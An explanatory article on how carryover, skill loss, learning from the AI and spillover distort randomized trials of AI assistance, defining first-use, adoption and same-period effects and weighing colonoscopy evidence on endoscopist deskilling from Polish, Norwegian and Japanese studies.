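# Spillover and learning contamination in randomized trials of AI assistance

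## How AI use changes the people a trial compares

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how an AI tool affects people's work. Participants do the same kind of work with the AI (the AI-assisted condition) and without it (the unaided condition), and the researchers compare the results. For example, doctors might examine scans with and without software that marks suspicious areas, or programmers might fix bugs with and without a coding assistant.

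The comparison can mislead when work with the AI changes the people who then do the unaided work. A doctor may learn from the software what an early tumour looks like, or may get out of the habit of searching the whole image, and either change can outlast access to the software. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026), in its account of how AI use alters the user, cites an observational study in Poland in which doctors found precancerous growths less often in unaided colonoscopies after AI assistance had become routine. Carryover is any change in a person's later performance caused by their own earlier use of the AI. Carryover that affects a trial's comparison is called learning contamination. Spillover is an effect of one participant's AI use on another participant's results.

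### Random assignment and the control condition

The causal effect of the AI is the difference between how a person does a task with it and how the same person would do that task at the same moment without it. Researchers can observe only one of these results. A doctor who has read a scan with the software's marks on it, for example, cannot go back and read it fresh. Researchers therefore have to substitute the results of other people, or of the same people on other tasks, for the missing result.

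The two groups in a trial have to be comparable. If employees chose for themselves whether to use an AI tool, the keener and more technically skilled might choose it more often, and the comparison would mix the tool's effect with the effects of their enthusiasm and skill. Random assignment, by coin toss or computer, prevents ability from influencing who gets the AI. With enough participants, the two groups have roughly the same mix of talent and experience, so the difference between their average results estimates the AI's average effect. Suppose a group of analysts would average 60 points on a test unaided and 70 with the AI. If a random half use the AI, they will average close to 70 and the other half close to 60. The gap of about 10 points estimates the average effect, although no analyst took the test both ways.

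In a trial of AI assistance, the control group works without the AI. This "unaided" condition needs a definition, because people always have some tools. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI improves people's performance on a task. Some control groups in such studies had basic internet search, while others had human experts or alternative software. One researcher recalled that programmers already had autocomplete before the AI coding assistant Copilot. A trial therefore measures what the AI adds to whatever the control group has.

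### The assumption that AI assistance strains

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it does not keep the AI from influencing the unaided results afterwards. For that, researchers rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption. Applied to AI assistance, it requires that the result of a task depend only on the condition assigned to that task, and not on the conditions in which the person worked earlier or the conditions of other people.

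*Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) splits the assumption into two requirements. A treatment must have the same effect on a person however that person came to receive it, and other people's treatments must not alter that effect. The paper illustrates a failure with an imaginary trial of cycling and weight loss. Everyone in the cycling group rides 30 miles a week on a local path, but some ride on its hills and others on the flat. If the terrain changes the result for some riders, "cycling" is really two treatments, and those riders have no single result under it. The comparison group doesn't have this problem, since there is only one way of not cycling.

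However, a person working without an AI may never have used it, or may have used it all last month. A trial that counts both as "unaided" has at least two versions of its control condition, whereas the textbook example of the hills and the flat had only one. The AI-assisted condition also has versions, because people learn how to operate a tool and how far to trust it. In both conditions, the version depends on the person's exposure history, meaning how much that person used the AI before the task.

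Drug trials face a milder form of the difficulty, and their standard remedy is a washout, a pause between treatments. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, a paper on trials in which a single patient alternates between treatments, explains that the pause lets one treatment leave the body before the next begins. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that researchers can choose the length of the pause from the drug's half-life, the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half. If the half-life is six hours, less than 0.5% of the drug remains after two days.

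Researchers have no standard figure for how quickly a skill fades. A doctor who has learned to recognise an early tumour may remember how for years, so a pause of two weeks or two months may have little effect. Skills that have weakened from lack of practice may recover if the doctor works unaided during the pause. The same pause could therefore undo some of the harm while leaving the learning in place, and nobody knows in advance how much of each will remain.

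Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out another difference from drugs: the person who receives the assistance is often not the person whose outcome researchers measure. An alert goes to the physician, for example, but the trial records what happens to the patient. A change in one physician can therefore affect the results of many patients, including those the physician treats without the alert.

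### Four routes of distortion

AI use can distort the unaided results in four ways: learning from the AI, skill loss, contamination of access, and spillover. The first two are forms of carryover, because they come from the participant's own earlier AI use.

**Learning from the AI** improves a person's later unaided work. The tool shows worked examples, points out errors and draws attention to features the person overlooked. Someone who attempts a case before seeing the AI's answer also gets a correction while the reasoning is still fresh. In a trial, people who have learned this way do better in the unaided condition than people who have never used the tool, so the benefit of AI assistance looks smaller than it would if the unaided group had never used it.

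**Skill loss**, or deskilling, makes later unaided work worse, and the same tool can cause it. When an assistant supplies the answer, the user loses a chance to practice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, which described how manual and cognitive skills weaken through disuse and how operators come to monitor an automated aid less carefully and favor its recommendations. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for mathematics, cites a related principle from cognitive science, that active engagement with material produces more lasting learning than passive processing. In a trial, skill loss lowers the unaided results, so the tool looks more useful than it would if compared with people who had kept in practice.

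Whether AI use improves or weakens a person's own skills depends on what they do with the tool, and both can happen at once. A programmer might learn the conventions of an unfamiliar language from an assistant's code while losing the habit of tracing faults by hand. Wang and Baiocchi use one quantity for both, the "skilling effect", which is positive when past AI use has improved unaided decisions and negative when it has worsened them. A value near zero could mean that skills did not change, or that a gain and a loss cancelled out.

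A drop in performance when the AI is removed does not by itself show skill loss. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that the person may be exactly as capable as before and simply lack a useful aid, much as an accountant slows down without a spreadsheet. Establishing skill loss requires comparing the person's unaided work with what it would have been without the earlier AI use, rather than with their AI-assisted results.

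**Contamination of access** occurs when control participants use an AI against the trial's rules. If the AI helps, their results improve and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected such cheating to matter much more than in drug trials, especially where the control group may use the internet. Control patients in a drug trial can rarely obtain the experimental drug, but a participant with internet access can easily open a chatbot. Contamination of access can also cause carryover, because a control participant who uses the AI once may learn something that improves every later task.

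**Spillover** can change the results of participants who follow the trial's rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group. The templates improve the colleagues' work, which shrinks the measured effect. If control participants hear about the tool from colleagues and start using it themselves, the guidelines call that contamination, so the two differ in who uses the AI. Spillover can also make a tool seem better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi mention competition for scarce resources such as intensive care beds. If alerts lead some physicians to transfer more patients to intensive care, physicians without alerts may find no beds for theirs.

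Some other changes in a control group resemble these but have different causes. Over an eight-week programming study, people in both conditions improve through ordinary practice. The guidelines also describe control participants who work harder to prove they can match the AI, and others who become discouraged because they did not get it. Keeping the AI and its products away from the control group does not prevent either reaction.

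### Three types of trial

How far a trial is open to each route depends largely on what the researchers assign at random.

In a **task-randomized trial**, researchers assign each task or patient to AI or no AI, so the same person works in both conditions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a study in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge decided whether to detain arrested people before trial. The judge saw an algorithm's risk score on even-numbered cases and no score on odd-numbered ones. Using the same judge in both conditions keeps differences in talent between judges from affecting the comparison. But the analysis treats the cases as independent, and Raji and Liu doubt that they are. People like to be consistent, so the judge might ignore the score altogether because it is available only half the time,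 or might infer patterns from the scored cases and apply them to the others. The second effect is a form of carryover and can begin with the first score the judge sees.

In a **person-randomized trial**, each person works in only one condition. Researchers might give 50 of 100 programmers a coding assistant for a month while the other 50 work without it. Whatever the first 50 learn or forget affects only their own results, because none of them contributes to the unaided average.

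In a **crossover trial**, each person works in both conditions, in random order. Half of a group of radiologists might read scans with AI in March and without it in April, while the other half do the reverse. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, such a trial can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many people, or fewer, because each participant serves as their own comparison. The same paper notes that if an active drug comes first and its effect lingers, the placebo that follows can appear to work, a problem that is unlikely when the placebo comes first. Likewise, a lingering effect of AI (carryover) could distort the April readings of the radiologists who began with it, but not the March readings of those who began without it. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension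 of the CONSORT standard for reporting medical trials, says researchers should report the potential for carryover and the length of any washout (a gap between conditions) when whole groups, such as hospitals, cross over.

| | Learning from the AI and skill loss | Contamination of access | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-randomized | Yes, from the first AI-assisted task onwards; skill loss mainly in long trials | Yes; participants have the tool at hand between unaided tasks | Yes, if several participants are in contact |
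| Person-randomized | Only through AI use before the trial or against its rules | Yes | Yes, especially within teams and classes |
| Crossover | Yes, in the unaided period of those who had the AI first | Yes; some participants must give up a tool they already know | Yes, if people in different conditions are in contact |

A person-randomized trial's protection against carryover starts on its first day. If all 100 programmers had used coding assistants for two years beforehand, random assignment would give both groups about the same exposure history, but the control group would still consist of people who had used an assistant. The comparison between the groups would be fair, but it would provide little evidence about programmers without that experience.

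Many trials put the same person in both conditions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Each person stayed in one condition in 124 of them. Another 65 were crossover trials with individually assigned participants, and 52 assigned single decisions or blocks of decisions to conditions. Most of the rest assigned whole groups or used no random assignment. Researchers in only 51 of the 274 trials checked whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after they withdrew the algorithm, so at least 66 of the 117 crossover and task-randomized trials had no such check. The counts are approximate because an AI tool did the searching and screening, and a single human reviewer corrected its data. The review also excluded creative tasks such as writing.

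## Stating which effect the trial should estimate

Before choosing a design, researchers have to decide what quantity the trial should estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, which covers medical trials that randomize whole groups, recommends describing the estimand precisely so that clinicians, patients and policy makers can judge whether a result is relevant to them. "The effect of the AI on diagnostic accuracy" is not precise enough, because accuracy with the AI and accuracy without it may both depend on how much the doctors have already used it.

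### Four scores

Let Y(a,h) be a group's average score on a task, where a is 1 if the group works with the AI and 0 if it works without it. The group's exposure history is h, with h = 0 meaning that no one in the group has used the AI before. The table gives invented values on a 100-point scale.

| | Never used the AI | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Working without the AI | Y(0,0) = 60 | Y(0,h) = 55 (skill loss) or 66 (learning from the AI) |
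| Working with the AI | Y(1,0) = 70 | Y(1,h) = 74 |

In this example, regular use raises the score with the AI from 70 to 74 because people get better at operating the tool. Unaided work could improve or get worse, so the table has two values for it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed experiments mostly with students and novices and found effects on unaided capability that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

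All four scores describe the same people at the same date, so Y(0,0) is the score they would get today if they had never used the AI. This may differ from the score they got before the AI arrived. Suppose a group of trainees scored 50 a year ago, would have reached 60 after a year of unaided practice, and reached only 55 after a year with the AI. Researchers who compared this year's score with last year's would see a 5-point gain and miss that the AI left the trainees' unaided skill 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

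The value of Y(0,0) also depends on what people would have done instead of using the AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, gives a hypothetical example about checking online claims. People who practiced with an AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly without it, as do people who practiced unaided, while people who did not practice score 60%. The effect of practicing with the AI is therefore zero compared with unaided practice and 10 points compared with no practice. At work, the usual alternative to doing a task with the AI is doing it unaided, so Y(0,0) here includes that practice. Wang and Baiocchi make the same choice in their definitions, where a person who never receives assistance makes as many decisions as one who always does.

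Summarizing someone's past in a single h is a simplification. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, study a similar problem, where a person's result depends on their own treatment and on the treatments of people around them. They call a summary of the surrounding treatments an exposure mapping, which is valid only if any two patterns of treatment with the same summary have the same effect. If h counts AI-assisted tasks, for example, then 100 tasks last week must leave a person as skilled as 100 tasks spread over last year. Researchers who doubt this can define h more narrowly, perhaps as six months of daily use up to the day of the test.

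### Three effects and the decisions they serve

The first-use effect is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the difference the AI makes to people who have not used it before. In the example it is 70 − 60 = 10 points. Researchers running a first trial of a new tool usually want to estimate this effect, since nobody has experience with the tool yet.

The adoption effect is Y(1,h) − Y(0,0), or 74 − 60 = 14 points. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool needs this number because it compares experienced users, who will do most of the assisted work after the first few weeks, with staff who never took up the tool. The effect depends on how long people have used the AI, so a claim about it should give a period, such as "after six months". Wang and Baiocchi call this the global effect. They do not try to estimate it for indefinite use, because that would require strong modelling assumptions or very large datasets.

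The same-period difference, Y(1,h) − Y(0,h), is the immediate loss in points when the AI has an outage or is withdrawn. Trattner calls it the "tool-removal cost". The loss is 74 − 55 = 19 points if regular users have lost skill, and 74 − 66 = 8 points if they have learned from the AI. After a permanent withdrawal, the loss could change. For example, if people who had fallen to 55 recovered to 60 by working unaided, it would shrink from 19 points to 14.

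The adoption effect is 14 points whether unaided skill has fallen to 55 or risen to 66, because the hospital's staff are working with the AI. The change in skill matters when the AI is unavailable. If it is unavailable for one task in ten, the average score after adoption is 0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × 55 = 72.1 with skill loss and 73.2 with learning, both far above 60. Skill loss would cancel the average benefit only if the AI were unavailable for about three-quarters of tasks. However, outages could do more harm than the average reflects if they fell on the tasks where mistakes are most serious.

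Researchers who estimate both the first-use and adoption effects can also estimate how regular use changes performance with the AI. Wang and Baiocchi call this change, Y(1,h) − Y(1,0), the habituation effect. It is 4 points in the example. If a tool makes people worse at first but regular use makes up for it, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use it on actual cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. If a tool helps at first and the benefit then fades, users may have begun to accept its advice uncritically, or grown tired of its alerts and stopped reading them. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

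### How far the same-period difference can mislead

The effect a trial estimates depends on its participants' history of using the AI. In a person-randomized trial among people new to the AI, the control group stays unexposed, so the later results estimate the adoption effect. In a task-randomized trial, participants bring the same history to both conditions, so once they have some experience with the AI, the result is a same-period difference. A crossover trial falls in between, because only some participants have used the AI before they work unaided.

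To see how the same-period difference is related to the adoption effect, add and subtract Y(0,0):

Y(1,h) − Y(0,h) = [Y(1,h) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(0,h) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the adoption effect and the second is the change in unaided skill. If people lose skill, the result is 14 − (−5) = 19, so the trial overstates the adoption effect by the 5 points they lost. If they learn from the AI, the result is 14 − 6 = 8, so the trial understates the effect by the 6 points they gained.

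The comparison with the first-use effect has one more term, because performance with the AI has also changed:

Y(1,h) − Y(0,h) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,h) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,h) − Y(0,0)]

The same-period difference equals the first-use effect, plus the change in aided performance, minus the change in unaided skill. In the example, this is 10 + 4 − (−5) = 19 with skill loss and 10 + 4 − 6 = 8 with learning. Research on spillover uses a similar decomposition, but with exposure to other people's treatment in place of a person's own past. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) traces this decomposition to Hudgens and Halloran (2008), whose "total effect" combines a direct effect of a person's own treatment with an indirect effect of treatment within the group.

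The next table varies the two changes while keeping the starting scores of 60 and 70, so the first-use effect is always 10. The last two columns show whether the same-period difference overestimates or underestimates each effect.

| Change in unaided score | Change in score with the AI | Same-period difference | As an estimate of the first-use effect | As an estimate of the adoption effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
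| −5 | +4 | 19 | Too high (true value 10) | Too high (true value 14) |
| +6 | +4 | 8 | Too low (10) | Too low (14) |
| +6 | +6 | 10 | Correct (10) | Too low (16) |
| +6 | +9 | 13 | Too high (10) | Too low (19) |
| 0 | +4 | 14 | Too high (10) | Correct (14) |
| 0 | −4 | 6 | Too low (10) | Correct (6) |

When people improve by 6 points in both conditions, the improvements cancel and the same-period difference equals the first-use effect. But this difference understates the adoption effect, which is now 16 points. Learning from the AI is one of the benefits of adopting it, and the unaided scores in the trial also include that learning.

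Statisticians have described this cancellation in other settings. *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR) for Estimating the Recurring Individual Treatment Effect* (2022) gives an example in which last period's treatment affects this period's result but doesn't change the effect of this period's treatment. Karwa and colleagues prove that something similar holds for exposure through other people. If a person's own treatment and their exposure contribute separately to the result, comparing treated with untreated people gives the effect of treatment at zero exposure, whatever exposures occurred in the trial.

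Equal improvement is plausible if the AI tool teaches general knowledge that is as useful with the tool as without it. It is less plausible if the tool already supplies what people have learned. For example, a doctor who has learned from the tool what an early tumour looks like may benefit more on scans where the tool is not pointing out tumours.

### Exposure grows during the trial

If participants begin as newcomers, h starts at zero and rises as they use the AI. Suppose that over six months their scores rise steadily from 70 to 74 with the AI and fall steadily from 60 to 55 without it. The difference between the conditions grows from 10 points, which is the first-use effect, to 19, and averages 14.5 over the trial. That average is close to the adoption effect of 14 only by coincidence. If unaided scores had risen to 66 instead, the difference would have shrunk from 10 to 8 and averaged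 9, but the adoption effect would still have been 14.

The length of the trial therefore affects its result. If researchers had stopped the skill-loss version after three months, the average difference would have been 12.25 points instead of 14.5, with the same people and tool.

Scores also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI use: people gain ordinary experience, the mix of patients shifts, and resources run short. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the adoption effect can also change during a trial because of habituation or because the first-use effect has changed. A difference between results in the first and sixth months therefore does not by itself show that exposure caused the change.

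Participants in a task-randomized trial also use the AI on only some tasks, so they build up less exposure than they would after full adoption. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result even if AI use has no effect on unaided skill. In one of their models, people become more likely to agree with the AI as they use it more. Suppose that constant use would eventually raise the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, and that the AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions. Switching to the AI's answer then corrects a mistake 80% of the time and introduces one 20% of the time, so the extra agreement adds (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 percentage points of accuracy. People who use the AI on half their tasks get half the exposure and gain only 6 points, so a long trial understates the adoption effect by 6 points. The bias can also go the other way. In a model where wrong alerts gradually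 lead people to ignore the tool, trial participants see fewer wrong alerts, so the trial overstates how useful the tool would be in constant use.

The judge who ignores a score shown in only half of cases is an extreme version of this problem. Raji and Liu model such a judge, who follows the algorithm only if its recommendations have appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that showed recommendations in half of cases would find no effect, although full adoption would change many decisions.

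More data from the same kind of trial would not solve this problem. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a statistics paper on experiments that repeatedly change a unit's treatment, notes that companies often want to compare treating all the time with never treating, but cannot estimate this without strong assumptions about how outcomes behave. In a trial that assigns tasks by coin toss, very few people remain unexposed for long. A participant's tenth task gives information about Y(0,0) only if all ten tosses came up "no AI", which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The median participant in the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed made 28 decisions, and the chance of 28 such tosses in a row is about 1 in 268 million. A person-randomized trial avoids this by keeping some participants unaided throughout.

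### When everyone already uses AI

One objection is that people without exposure to AI are becoming rare. If every programmer uses AI, Y(0,0) no longer describes any actual programmer, and the same-period difference may seem to be the only effect worth estimating.

For some decisions, the comparison should hold past AI use, h, fixed. A company might be working out how much to spend on protection against outages, or whether to allow AI on a particular kind of task next week. Its employees already use AI regularly, and neither decision will change their past use.

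But the same-period difference does not show whether AI use has changed people's skills. A difference of 19 points could come from scores of 74 and 55, or from scores of 79 and 60. If people who had never used the AI would score 60, unaided work has deteriorated in the first case and stayed the same in the second. Trattner recommends reporting the assisted and unaided averages alongside the difference, which would distinguish these cases. But an unaided average of 55 could be a fall from 60 or a rise from 50, and only an estimate of Y(0,0) can show which.

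A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates the problem. Since August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers had submitted more than 800 of their own programming tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had also taken part in METR's early 2025 trial, which found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In the new trial, these ten took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The change could be due to better tools, more experience using them, or slower work without AI, and comparing the two trials cannot separate these causes.

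METR doubts that the new trial measured even the same-period difference reliably. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. So as AI use becomes universal, the same-period difference may get harder to estimate too.

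The performance of people who have never been exposed to AI also remains relevant to some decisions. A medical school deciding whether first-year students should use AI needs to know how they would develop without it, and so does a profession considering whether its members should do part of their work unaided. First-year students may have used chatbots for years without ever using AI to read a scan. Researchers can still estimate a first-use effect for a new tool among people who have used other AI systems, if they say they studied this population.

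*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for such statements, in which researchers name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison condition, and the study period. For the running example, the claim might read: "Among analysts who had never used an AI system, six months of regular use raised their scores with the AI to 14 points above what they would have scored after six months of unaided work."

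## Judging the likely carryover: colonoscopy

Researchers planning a trial need some idea of how large carryover is likely to be. Colonoscopy, an examination of the large intestine with a camera, provides useful evidence because several hospitals have used AI with some patients and not others, and recorded what the same doctors found in each group.

The evidence conflicts. In Poland, experienced doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell by about a fifth within a few months after AI was introduced. Researchers in Norway and Japan found no such decline. If the Polish result reflects skill loss and holds widely, many randomized trials have compared AI assistance with the unaided work of doctors whose skills AI had already weakened.

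### How doctors and software find adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly withdraws it while searching the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled estimate, from studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row, that a single examination misses about 26% of adenomas.

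The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. According to Altal and colleagues, each extra percentage point is associated with about a 3% lower relative risk of later cancer. But the rate also depends on who the patients are, since adenomas are more common in men and in older people. A rate may therefore fall because the doctor is missing more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

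Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's image as the doctor withdraws the scope and marks anything that looks like a polyp, usually with a box on the screen. The doctor decides whether the mark is right. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to clean the lining and look behind its folds. Carryover could affect how well doctors recognise polyps or how thoroughly they look for them.

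### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite this study as an example of skill loss. The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomized trial of AI in cancer screening in which the date of the examination determines whether the doctor has AI. The software switched on and off automatically by date for every patient, including those who had come because of symptoms or for follow-up rather than for screening.

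Budzyń and colleagues looked back at these non-screening colonoscopies over roughly three months before the software arrived and three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies without AI (22.4%) and in 186 of 734 with AI (25.3%). The table compares each pair of rates. The confidence interval in the first row comes from Budzyń and colleagues, and the other two come from the standard formula for a difference between two proportions.

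| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided after the AI's arrival, minus unaided before | −6.0 | −10.5 to −1.6 |
| With AI, minus unaided in the same period | +3.0 | −1.5 to +7.5 |
| With AI, minus unaided before the AI's arrival | −3.1 | −7.5 to +1.4 |

The second row is the same-period difference. The third estimates the adoption effect, if the detection rate before AI arrived is a fair stand-in for the rate the doctors would have had later without ever using it. A trial confined to the later period would therefore suggest that doctors using AI find adenomas in 3 more patients per 100, while a comparison with their earlier work would suggest 3 fewer. The six-point gap between these estimates is the fall in unaided detection, the apparent loss of skill, and it is statistically significant. Neither three-point difference is significant,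 so either comparison is compatible with AI helping, harming or making no difference.

The loss, if real, may have been confined to less serious growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per procedure before they began using AI and 0.063 after. They found cancer in six of these patients before and eight after.

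The fall was also uneven. The published counts imply that unaided detection dropped by 12.1, 8.4, 3.8 and 0.8 points at the four centres. Without the centre that had the largest drop, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues offer no firm explanation for this contrast, but it means that a handful of doctors account for much of the result.

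### Other explanations for the fall

The date determined which of the later patients had AI, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, even without the first 100 at each centre. Patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues did not have data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to check whether they hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the periods also fell in different seasons.

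In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) calls differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. But the differences that Budzyń and colleagues measured are too small to explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Across the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, which is unlikely when the median fell by only three years. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the detection rate by about half a point. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms only moved the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69, where 1 would mean no change in the odds of finding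 an adenoma.

However, adjustment cannot remove unrecorded differences. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

The AI-assisted colonoscopies provide another check, because a change in patients or workload would have affected them too. In randomized trials, AI raises the detection rate by about 21% in relative terms. If the doctors' skills never changed and the later patients had fewer adenomas, so that 22.4% was their normal unaided rate, the rate with AI should have been about 27%. The actual rate was 25.3%, with an interval from 22.2% to 28.5% that includes 27%, so this explanation fits.

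Skill loss can explain these results only with an extra assumption. If the patients had not changed and AI had its usual effect on doctors whose skills are intact, the AI-assisted rate should have been about 34%. The observed rate was 25.3%, so either the doctors also became worse at working with the AI, or AI adds little or nothing to the work of experienced doctors who have never used it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second possibility, which would also explain why the AI-assisted rate was no higher than the rate before AI was introduced. Their data cannot distinguish a change in patients from a loss of skill.

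Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others. Centres that happen to have an unusually good few months tend to do worse afterwards, and the two centres with the highest starting rates (39.7% and 29.4%) had the largest falls. But it would explain the fall in the average only if the four centres as a group had started from an unusually good period, and nothing in the study suggests that they did.

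Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But the same experience makes it less plausible that AI eroded their skills so quickly. The 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies amount to about 39 per doctor. The doctors' actual exposure was higher, since this figure leaves out screening patients and the first weeks of use, but it was still small compared with their previous experience.

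### Detection after the AI was taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and the analysis covers 5,013 in total. Six doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not depend on laboratory analysis.

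| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, mostly because of which doctors were still contributing patients rather than because of learning. The three with the highest starting rates performed 338 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. After Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34.

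The experienced doctors are the closer match to those in Poland. Their unaided rate fell by 1.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. The odds ratio is 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish estimate also has a wide interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest loss would be compatible with both studies.

The Norwegian measure could also have missed a loss like the one in Poland. It excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues also had no comparison group of doctors who were never exposed to the AI. The less experienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, so they could have improved through ordinary practice, and this could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues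 acknowledge this problem, although they found no significant relation between detection and time in the study.

Of the six experienced doctors, three had lower rates after AI than before it and three had higher rates. But with about 100 colonoscopies per phase, chance alone can easily shift a doctor's rate by 6 or 7 points.

### Three years of alternating use

Japanese doctors worked under conditions closer to those in Poland. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. The researchers matched patients in the AI rooms with similar patients in the other rooms, leaving 2,356 in each group. They tracked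 detection with a running total that shows whether performance is rising or falling.

Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced continued to improve when working unaided, and the others showed no significant change. Those who improved may have learned from the AI, but three years of practice might have produced the same improvement, and again no doctors worked without AI throughout for comparison. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish finding as a fall after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and all were highly experienced.

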